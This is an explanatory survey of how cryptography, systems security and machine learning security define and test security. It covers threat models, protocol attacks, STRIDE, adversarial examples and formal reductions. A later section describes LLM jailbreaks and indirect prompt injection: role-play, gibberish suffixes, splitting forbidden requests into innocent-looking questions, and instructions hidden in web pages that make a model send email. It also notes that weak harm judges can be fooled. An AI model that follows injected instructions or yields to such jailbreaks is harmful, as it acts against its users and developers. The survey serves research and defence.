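# Research norms in cryptography, systems security and machine learning security

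## The three fields and how each decides that something is secure

Cryptography, systems security and machine learning security are the parts of computer science that deal with systems under attack. Researchers in all three build things that others will try to break, and publish papers arguing that those things will withstand attack. The fields differ considerably in what a paper must contain to convince its readers. These expectations are research norms, the required practices for a field's papers and the researchers who write them.

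Cryptographers typically study ciphers, which scramble a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. One standard cipher, AES-128, has a 128-bit key, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Cryptographers typically claim that no known attack on such a cipher finds the key faster than trying the keys one by one. For some other schemes, they can offer a reduction, a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be infeasible.

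Systems security studies working computers, typically their operating systems, the software that runs all the other programs on a machine and keeps them apart. A paper might claim that a malicious program cannot read another program's memory, provided the hardware works and the attacker has no physical access to the machine. Few people in this field expect perfect security. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson for the view that no real system is perfectly secure, and that security in practice means making attacks harder until the cost of protection balances the losses.

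Machine learning security is the youngest of the three fields. It studies models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. An image classifier, for instance, assigns a label to a picture, and a language model produces text. The typical claim in this field is a percentage. In a 2018 talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, described a detector his group had built (Evans, 2018). It runs a classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of the attack images and missed 1.8%, which a cryptographer would look at first, and it raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of the ordinary images.

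### Why a good average says little about security

Machine learning researchers normally judge a model by holding back part of their data, running the trained model on it and counting the correct answers. This count predicts fairly well how often the model will be right if future inputs come from the same source as the test data, but an attacker's inputs do not. A model with 99% accuracy misclassifies one image in a hundred, and an attacker can search for such an image or make one.

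In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, showed the difference between ordinary and security evaluation as a change to one line of code. The usual program scores the model on the test inputs. The security version scores it on A(test inputs, model), where A is an attack. Because A takes the model as an argument, each model gets its own test set, with inputs chosen to make it fail. The score also depends on how good A is, so a high score may mean that the model is strong or that the attack was poor. Ordinary test accuracy does not have this ambiguity.

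A classifier can score far lower on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. In the lecture *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Evans (2019) reported on an undefended classifier that correctly labelled 99.43% of ordinary handwritten digits but only 13.0% of digits altered by standard attacks. For a classifier of photographs, the figures were 69.70% and 2.78%.

Malware is a plainer case because the attacker is real and can test a file before sending it. Evans and two colleagues randomly deleted, inserted and replaced parts of 500 malicious PDF files. They kept the variants that still did their damage when opened and that a classifier rated less malicious. Some files needed long chains of changes, but Evans reported that a single insertion was enough to disguise 162 of the 500. A classifier's average accuracy on malware already in circulation would not have revealed this weakness.

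### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The altered digits and the disguised PDFs are adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Much of the research on images also requires the altered picture to be within a small distance of the original, but the definition that Evans quotes from the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow doesn't include this condition.

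Language models have brought two further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly and calls this form "indirect".

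Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model completely, including its architecture and its parameters (the numbers set during training), and can calculate how to change each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a list of labels with the model's confidence in each, or just one label. NIST calls everything in between gray-box.

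Attacks are still possible with only black-box access, but they take more work, and how much more varies enormously from one input to another. In one experiment that Evans described, an attack tried to make a classifier label pictures of airplanes as frogs. The five easiest pictures needed between 9,728 and 13,824 queries each, while the attack had still not succeeded on the five hardest after 256,000.

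### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers expect a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. This rule is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883, when armies wanted to send secrets by telegraph. The second requirement, as translated by Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the system must not require secrecy and the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Another is that keys must be easy to change, which explains much of the principle's appeal. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but losing a secret method means it needs a new one. Petitcolas notes that designers only have to treat the method as public while they are creating it, and Kerckhoffs did not ask them to publish it.

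In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon restated the principle as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He gave two answers to the objection that real enemies often don't know it. First, if the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key, so the theory already covers that case. Second, the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and it is realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually find out which system is used.

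White-box access applies the same assumption to models, but imperfectly. A cipher's key is a small secret that its owner can replace quickly, and a classifier has nothing comparable. If the owner treats the model's parameters as the key, replacing them means training the model again. A new AES key makes the stolen one worthless, but a retrained model may share many of the old model's weaknesses, because adversarial examples made on one model often work on another. Evans gave success rates for attackers who prepared images on their own models and aimed for a particular wrong label. These images fooled the target model 61.6% of the time for handwritten digits, but only 3.4% of the time for a large collection of photographs.

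### What each field counts as broken

At the end of his 2018 talk, Evans showed a table comparing the three fields by the attacker's probability of success, their threat models and the role of proofs. A threat model states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker against whom researchers claim security. In 2019 Carlini reused the comparison, crediting Evans, and added the probability at which each field would call a system broken. The table below combines the two versions and adds the number of attempts that each probability implies. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average.

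| | Cryptography | Systems security | Machine learning security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed chance of a successful attack | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻³² | 2⁻¹ |
| Average attempts needed | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 4.3 billion | 2 |
| Counts as broken at | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁰ |
| Average attempts needed then | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1 million | 1 |
| Threat models | information-theoretic, resource-bounded | capabilities, motivations, rationality | white-box, black-box |
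| Proofs | required | common | "making progress?" |

In both cryptography and machine learning, a doubling of the attacker's chances separates a secure system from a broken one, but the doublings lie at opposite ends of the scale. In machine learning, a defence that fails half the time still counts as secure, and counts as broken only when it fails every time. Carlini explained the cryptographers' standard in a 2025 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. An attack that found an AES-128 key in 2¹²⁷ steps, half the number needed to try every key, would not finish before the heat death of the universe. Cryptographers would still call AES broken and start thinking about a replacement, because attacks only get better. Carlini guessed that a nation could manage about 2⁸⁰ steps if it really tried, so cryptographers would give up on AES while the attack was still some 47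 doublings away from being practical.

That column is less exaggerated than it looks. In the same interview, Carlini said that adversarially trained classifiers (models whose training includes adversarial examples) are 50%, 60% or perhaps 70% accurate under the kind of attack they trained on. Those are good results by the field's standards, but he said that to an attacker, 70% means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

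Still, Evans and Carlini's numbers illustrate what each field expects and were not measured. An "attempt" also means something different in each column, such as a guess at a key in one and an altered picture in another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity, and shows that comparisons between published jailbreak studies often fail this condition. A comparison across three fields cannot meet it. The "2 attempts" figure also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. A success rate of one half could mean that attacks work half the time on every input, or that they always work on half of the inputs and never on the rest. The airplane pictures suggest something closer to the second case.

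In the row on proofs, "Required" is too strong for cryptography as a whole, since AES has no general proof of security. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that its designers can prove that particular known attacks will fail, and that the rest of the evidence is that the best people have tried to break it for some 25 years without success.

### "Before Shannon"

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Bruce Schneier compares machine learning security to code-breaking in the 1990s, a young field with so little settled that newcomers could easily find something to publish. Carlini, in his 2019 talk, considered the same comparison too generous. He said "We are crypto pre-Shannon", which puts the field more than seventy years behind cryptography, rather than twenty.

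The difference is that cryptographers in the 1990s, though they broke plenty of ciphers, could say precisely what a secure one would be. This precision began with Shannon, who defined a cipher as perfectly secret if an enemy who intercepts the encrypted message assigns every possible message the same probability as before the interception. He proved that such ciphers exist and that they need at least as many keys as there are possible messages. He could also calculate how much intercepted text is enough to determine the message when a weaker cipher is used. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but 50 intercepted letters usually leave only one plausible English message, whereas 15 leave many. Without a theory of this kind, a designer's only evidence of security would be the large number of keys and the attacks that had failed so far.

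One of Carlini's two reasons for the claim was the comparison of success rates. On its own, this is rather weak evidence, because a field could have excellent definitions and still build poor defences.

Carlini's other reason was a set of pictures showing an original image and altered versions of it, two of them at the same distance of 75 from the original. He doesn't state the conclusion in his slides, but it is presumably that the distance, which researchers use to limit what an attacker may do, doesn't match what people see. This distance (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. Changing 10,000 pixels by one shade each gives a distance of 100, and so does changing a single pixel by 100 shades. The first change is probably invisible and the second is a visible dot. Evans had made the related objections a year earlier that a distance bound is a "very unnatural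 limit on adversary strength" and that it treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable to the attacker. This reason carries more weight, because researchers who cannot say what the attacker is allowed to do cannot say what it would mean to stop him. Cipher designers were in roughly the same position before 1949.

Carlini repeated the claim in 2021 and added a third reason, that models also fail on unaltered pictures simply because they come from a different source than the training data (Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*). Ege Cakar, a Harvard student, wrote up a guest lecture in which Carlini described another difference. A researcher can usually understand an ordinary security flaw given a week, but attacks on models often succeed without anyone being able to explain why.

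AES is the best argument against reading too much into the claim. Carlini noted in 2025 that decades of attacks and repairs had produced a very strong cipher without a general proof of its security, and that perhaps the same could happen with models. He was sceptical, partly because a model has to be useful first, while a cipher only has to resist attack.

Evans adopted the "pre-Shannon" label in his 2019 lecture and asked whether threat models for machine learning can become as precise as those in cryptography, and whether anyone can then prove strong security under them. The two answers could well differ. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) tries to achieve the first. It describes an attack on a model as a game with fixed rules about what the attacker may see and change, and scores the attacker by the probability of winning minus a baseline.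 If definitions like this work for real systems, Carlini's claim will be partly out of date, even if the defences keep failing.

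## Stating what the attacker knows and can do

Suppose a researcher claims that a new image classifier resists attack. A critic replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, sees the label change, and announces a successful attack. The researcher can fairly answer that this doesn't count, but if the researcher may decide after each attack whether it counts, no attack can refute the claim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. The paper calls for a threat model even from researchers with no interest in security, because some experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim.

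In machine learning security, a threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, and for a malware detector the only error that matters may be labelling a malicious file as harmless. Capabilities need a limit, because no defence would work against an attacker who could overwrite the model's parameters or replace the picture. The limit depends on the task. An altered image must usually stay within a small distance of the original, while a malware author only has to keep the program working.

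Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the whole defence. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. The secret can be random numbers that the defence draws afresh for every input, but not a single set of numbers that it adds to every output, because an attacker who knows what one output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to find the secret.

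A threat model also limits what critics can count as a break. If the designers claim robustness up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an altered picture at a distance of 3 does not break the defence. The result may still be worth publishing, since it may show that the defence has little practical use.

### From network protocols to checklists

Researchers studying network protocols faced the same problem around 1980. A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that two computers exchange, for example to pass on a secret or confirm each other's identity. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) warned that a saboteur might read protected messages without breaking the encryption, by manipulating the protocol.

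*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) specifies what an attacker can do. He can obtain every message that crosses the network. He is also a legitimate user, so he can start a conversation with anyone, and others may start one with him. He can't break the encryption, which Dolev and Yao assume to be perfect.

In Dolev and Yao's first example, a user, here called Alice, wants to send a secret to another user, Bob. She encrypts it with Bob's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only Bob can decrypt, and attaches her name. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret for whoever is named on the message and sending it back. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it, so Bob encrypts the secret for the attacker.

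The protocol becomes secure if the sender encrypts their name together with the secret. Dolev and Yao showed that adding a second layer of encryption, with the name only in the outer layer, makes the protocol breakable again. The attacker takes an encrypted message meant for Alice, wraps it in a new outer layer with his own name, and sends it to her. Alice removes both layers and returns the contents, encrypted for him. After two rounds of this, he has the secret. Dolev and Yao concluded that informal arguments for a protocol's security are prone to error, and they gave algorithms that decide, for two simple families of protocols, whether any attacker of this kind can succeed.

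Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, used nearly the same attacker to break a protocol from 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number, Bob returns it with one of his own, and Alice sends Bob's number back. Each message is encrypted for its recipient, and by the end each should be sure of the other's identity. Lowe's attack begins when Alice starts an ordinary session with the attacker, who re-encrypts her number for Bob and claims to be Alice. The attacker can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who expects a reply of exactly this form from him. She decrypts Bob's number and sends it to the attacker, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, the attacker could then request a transfer of £1,000 in her name.

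Bob can prevent the attack just by including his own name in his reply, yet the protocol was 17 years old when the attack was found. The attacker has to be someone Alice is willing to talk to, so anyone who pictures the attacker as an outsider tapping the line has no reason to look for this attack.

Describing the attacker explicitly also shows what a proof leaves out. Dolev and Yao treat encryption as unbreakable, so a protocol that is secure in their model can still be broken through its encryption, and at least one has been. Cryptographers cover that case by using formal games to define attackers.

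Large software products have far too many parts for a short list of assumptions to cover, and most of the engineers who build them are not security specialists. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) offered their colleagues at Microsoft six categories of threat to look for while designing a product, with initials that spell STRIDE. Adam Shostack, who later ran threat modelling at Microsoft, had published on threats to smart cards with Bruce Schneier at about that time. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, he describes papers of that era as experts sharing their results, and credits Kohnfelder and Garg with first structuring the search for threats.

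The method begins with a diagram of the people, programs, stored data and data flows in a system. The engineers then mark trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that have different privileges. For example, in a small web service where an accountant's clients upload and read tax documents, a trust boundary runs between the client's browser and the web server, because the accountant doesn't control the browser and the server can read every client's files. The engineers go through the diagram and look for each kind of threat. The threats and properties in this table follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the other two columns apply them to the example.

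| Threat | Property at stake | What could happen here | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in with a client's stolen password | A second login step |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the network alters a document during upload | An encrypted connection that detects changes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A client deletes a document and later denies it | A log that clients cannot edit |
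| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A client changes the document number in the web address and sees another client's file | An ownership check on every request |
| Denial of service | Availability | A program uploads huge files until the disk is full | A storage limit for each account |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A malicious upload exploits a bug and runs commands on the server | A separate program with few rights to open uploads |

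Engineers don't have to fix every threat they find. Kohnfelder and Garg thought a team could often reasonably leave a denial-of-service threat unfixed, as long as it recorded the threat and gave a reason.

Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, explains why the company moved from brainstorming to going through the diagram element by element. Brainstorming may work for experts, but the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers. To show the difficulty, he suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef. He claims only that the method is useful, not that it is correct.

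Engineers call a completed STRIDE table a threat model, but it serves a different purpose from Dolev and Yao's assumptions. It lists what might go wrong and may include little about the attacker's strength. Shostack notes that makers of widely sold software find it hard to estimate attackers' resources because different customers face different attackers. The table is therefore good for finding flaws, but it doesn't by itself give a critic a precise claim to refute.

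### An attacker with eight steps per pixel

Machine learning researchers mostly defined the attacker very precisely. A digital image typically stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one per colour. In the standard threat model, the attacker starts from an ordinary test image, may raise or lower each number by at most 8, and succeeds if the classifier then gives a wrong label. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1.

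Robustness against this attacker can be measured. A classifier is robust on an image if it correctly labels every version of it within the attacker's limit, and its score is the share of test images on which it is robust. Nobody needs to inspect the altered images, because such small changes should not affect the correct label. Separate teams can compare their defences, and a critic knows exactly what would refute a claimed score.

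The score cannot be computed by trying every permitted picture. An image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with up to 17 permitted values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures within the limit. Researchers instead search by following the gradient, which measures how a small change to each number would affect the model's error. If the search finds a picture that fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust for the original image. If it finds nothing, such a picture may still exist, so any error in the published score makes it too high. By 2018, critics had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported.

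In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that hardly any real attacker has to start from a given image and make only changes that nobody could notice. They sorted attackers by how much freedom each has. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a thick border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can build the image from nothing. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. The researchers also looked for a real product whose attacker would be limited to unnoticeable changes and found none.

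Many papers had justified the threat model with the example of a stop sign that an attacker subtly alters so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Many defences make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack.

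They tested this point on the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which nobody had broken within its own distance bound. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused a misclassification, typically after about six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2014 paper that proposed the distance bound as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. He also co-signed Gilmer's critique but dissented from part of it. In his view, the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so a classifier with fewer errors on ordinary images isn't necessarily safer.

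A year later he co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which gives the usual reply to the critique. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they argue that a classifier that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, so robustness to small changes is still necessary. For an attacker who controls the pixels, this is almost a matter of logic, since anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones.

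The reply is weaker as a defence of the research programme. Solving a necessary part of a problem is useful only if the solution helps with the rest, and the digits experiment suggests it may not. Gilmer and colleagues say the best defences had been trained more or less directly on the distance bound, and that their robustness did not seem to carry over to other attackers.

### What attackers do in practice

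*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports three cases from industry. In the Facebook case, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first three check, in order, whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves unlike a normal user's. The fourth is a classifier that examines the content, and this is the layer research papers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically doesn't learn which layer was responsible. The first layer also stops the rapid repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

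The second case concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security firm's detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the paper's authors went through about 4,600 of them, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had computed a gradient, though they admit that they can't prove it. The sample also excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have been confident about it.

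Their third case is a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The number of queries, which papers often use to measure the effort behind an attack, was clearly a poor measure here. The first team used about half as many queries as the third, but it had two people and finished on day 42, while the third team was one person who finished on day 12. The 9,982 queries probably came from a script that needed little human effort. The days are not a clean measure either, because the winners spent part of their time waiting to see what their rivals did.

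Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% tested a real system, and 27% didn't mention economics. The papers also used basic terms differently. An attacker who knew everything about the model except its training data was "gray-box" in one paper and "white-box" in another.

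Apruzzese and colleagues would drop labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" and have researchers state what the attacker knows and can do for every component of a system, as well as what attack and defence would cost. The first half of this proposal was not new, since Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, had already treated the whole path from sensor to final action as open to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues don't object to research on all-knowing attackers, but they complain that companies have to set priorities and get little help from the literature.

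In the 2025 conference paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris calculate when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. A company can use an ordinary model with accuracy A or a robust one with accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when z = A × p. With an ordinary model that is 95% accurate and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match the ordinary one. It may also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model yet.

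This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives z = kAp / (1 − p + kp). For k = 10, the robust model can be 8.7 points less accurate and still break even, compared with 0.95 points when the costs are equal. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster takes out a loan and moves the money abroad.

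Their stronger argument is that a company can often stop an attack more cheaply outside the model. In one of their eight cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person) to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office, and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. Cylance, an antivirus company, could less easily do without a robust model, because anyone could obtain its product, take it apart and find text that made malware look harmless.

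The Cylance case also shows the limits of the advice. Raff and colleagues call attacks with complete knowledge of the model "impractical" against the average company, but that can't be true of a company that gives its model to customers or publishes it. They do recommend work on robust models for governments, companies that supply models to other companies, and targets as valuable as banks.

### Language models and the missing bound

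Despite its faults, the 8/255 attacker gave researchers a problem they could agree on. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a colleague (2026) argue that work on large language models (LLMs) lacks such a problem. They consider the pixel problem still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and say that researchers have now moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

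For jailbreaks, it is hard to define both success and what the attacker may do. A wrong image label is easy to recognise, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, and people without expertise often can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Attacks on image classifiers need a limit on how much the image can change, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, because the developer wants the model never to produce bomb instructions, whatever the user types. Researchers therefore allow role-play, long conversations and strings of gibberish, and some let the attacker retrain the model. But they can't count every input that yields harmful text as a successful attack, since asking the model to repeat a harmful passage reveals nothing new.

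Attacks are harder to find for related reasons. A program can change a pixel slightly and calculate the effect, but it can't change a word slightly, and it has no formula for harm to maximise. Researchers maximise substitutes for harm instead, such as the probability that the reply starts with "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues say that people still find better jailbreaks than programs do, though the comparison they cite dates from 2024. Defenders have difficulty too, because they can't automatically generate the worst inputs to train or test against. They also can't prove much about a property that nobody has defined. They are left with measures such as filtering outputs, randomly altering inputs, or training on known attacks.

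Researchers often score the results by asking a second language model whether each reply is harmful. Many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even when it isn't, and attackers may be able to fool them. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly, because both models miss the same harmful replies. A model that refuses everything would also look safe, so researchers must measure usefulness too, and no single test does that. Companies often update their models without saying so, so another team may be unable to repeat the experiment.

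The argument applies less well to prompt injection. The attacker often has an exact goal, such as making the model send an email, and in a simulated office a researcher can check whether the email went out. Rando and colleagues reply that such simulations take a lot of work to extend, that the hidden instructions can take any form, and that an attack may involve several steps that the researcher can't see. People write most of these attacks by hand, so developers mainly train their models against the known ones.

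The absence of a bound is probably not the main trouble. Dolev and Yao's saboteur can also send whatever he likes, but they could still determine which protocols withstand him because his goal is exact and every other user follows known rules. The goal of a jailbreak is vague, while the goal of a prompt injection can be exact, so prompt injection is the more promising of the two for a precise threat model. Nobody can write down the rules by which a language model turns its input into an action, so the prospects are better if the designers put part of the security into ordinary software around the model, whose rules they know.

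One of the four opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problems only look worse because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This is hard to dismiss, since Gilmer and colleagues had asked for that move in 2018. Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because some outputs are never acceptable, whereas a label such as "guacamole" is right for some images and wrong for others. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. Some defenders look for signs of misconduct inside the model, but researchers once tried to detect altered images in a similar way, and later attacks defeated those detectors.

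The third view is that filters and secrecy around the model may make harm rare enough, which is close to Raff and colleagues' position. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that the layers also prevent outsiders from testing the system rigorously. The last view is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the best attacks has barely improved.

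Rando and colleagues advise researchers to state in each paper whether it is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding. A demonstration against a real system can be valuable even if "harmful" remains vague, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems. One example is a jailbreak in which the attacker may only add a prefix of fixed length. If researchers can't solve such a problem, Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving the general one.

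It is reasonable to hope that defences developed for a toy problem will also help against other attackers, but Goodfellow and his co-authors had the same hope in 2014, and it has not been fulfilled so far. The pixel problem was useful because it was precise enough to expose bad defences, but its best solutions did little against other attackers. The same could easily happen with a new toy problem, so researchers should check early whether a defence that works on it also helps against attackers who ignore its limits.

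## Definitions and proofs in cryptography

Dolev and Yao assumed perfect encryption, which left open what encryption has to achieve and how to tell whether a cipher achieves it. Shannon had settled both questions for ciphers with at least as many keys as possible messages, but that requires keys too long for most uses. According to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), the only reason to trust ciphers with short keys before 1982 was that capable people had tried to break them and failed.

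In 1982 two graduate students, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, defined what an encryption scheme should achieve and proved that a scheme of theirs met the definition if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, thinks this turned cryptography from an art into a science. In *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, Rogaway (2016) estimates that roughly half of academic work in the field had come to follow the same pattern.

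### Secrecy as a game

Secrecy is easy to define badly. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) gives examples based on real cases. If a definition requires only that no attacker can find the key, a "cipher" that ignores the key and sends the message unchanged meets it. If it requires only that no attacker can recover the whole message, a cipher can encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable. Goldreich says that people proved their schemes met such definitions, and that others later broke the schemes.

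A better definition requires that an attacker can learn nothing about the original message from the encrypted one except its length. Cryptographers express this as a game in which the attacker can be any program. The version here, which Rogaway and three colleagues published in 1997, is for schemes in which the sender and recipient share a key.

Indistinguishability of encryptions is defined using two games, one real and one fake. In both, a referee picks a random secret key, and the attacker submits as many messages as it likes and gets an encrypted message back for each. In the real game, the referee encrypts the attacker's messages. In the fake game, the referee instead encrypts a string of zeros of the same length as each message. At the end, the attacker outputs 1 if it thinks the game was real and 0 if it thinks the game was fake. An encryption scheme has this property if no feasible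 attacker can tell the games apart, which means that encryptions of real messages are no more useful to such an attacker than encryptions of zeros.

The attacker's advantage is the probability that it outputs 1 in the real game minus the probability that it outputs 1 in the fake game. An attacker that always outputs 1 has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An attacker that outputs 1 in 90% of real games and 20% of fake ones has an advantage of 0.7.

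This definition rules out any cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way. The attacker submits two different messages of equal length. In the real game it gets two different results, since otherwise the recipient couldn't tell the messages apart. In the fake game it gets the same result twice, because the referee has encrypted the same zeros twice. The attacker can therefore always tell which game it is in, so its advantage is 1. Such a cipher would also fail in practice, because an eavesdropper could tell when a general repeated an order. Goldwasser and Micali concluded that encryption has to involve randomness.

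### A reduction, step by step

The other half of the method is to prove that a scheme does well in the game. A simple example is a scheme that uses a generator, a function that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one, for example from 100 bits to 200. The sender and recipient share a seed as their key and use it for only one message. To encrypt a 200-bit message, the sender runs the generator on the seed and flips each message bit where the output has a 1. This operation is called XOR, and the recipient decrypts by applying it to the encrypted message with the same generator output.

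The proof needs the hardness assumption that no feasible program can tell the generator's output from 200 truly random bits. The assumption covers only feasible programs because one with unlimited time could run the generator on all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and check whether a given string appears among the results.

Suppose an attacker has an advantage of 0.2 in the encryption game. We can use it inside a new program, the distinguisher, which receives a 200-bit string Y and must decide whether Y came from the generator or is truly random.

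The distinguisher runs the attacker and acts as the referee. When the attacker submits a message, the distinguisher flips a coin. On heads it returns the message XOR Y, as in the real game. On tails it returns Y, which equals a string of zeros XOR Y, as in the fake game. The distinguisher answers "generator" if the attacker guesses the coin correctly and "random" otherwise.

If Y is truly random, so is the message XOR Y. The attacker then sees random bits whichever message was encrypted, and guesses correctly half the time. If Y came from the generator, the attacker is playing the encryption game, and its advantage of 0.2 means it guesses correctly with probability ½ + 0.2/2 = 0.6. The distinguisher therefore answers "generator" 60% of the time when Y came from the generator and 50% of the time when Y is random, which gives it an advantage of 0.1. In general, the distinguisher has half the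 attacker's advantage and takes hardly any longer to run. So if no feasible program can recognise the generator's output with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, no feasible attacker can have an advantage above 2⁻³⁹ against the encryption scheme.

This argument, called a reduction, works for every attacker, including ones nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on how the attacker works. Goldreich considers this generality essential because an attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for whatever the designer failed to imagine. In his view, the designer can justify assumptions only about how much the attacker can compute.

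The proof's conclusion still depends on unproven assumptions. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, explain that all practical encryption schemes rest on hardness assumptions, because computer scientists don't yet have the tools to prove that the relevant problems have no efficient solution. One widely used assumption involves a public number g in a suitable mathematical group and two secret numbers, x and y. It holds that no feasible program, given gˣ and gʸ, can tell gˣʸ from g raised to an unrelated random power.

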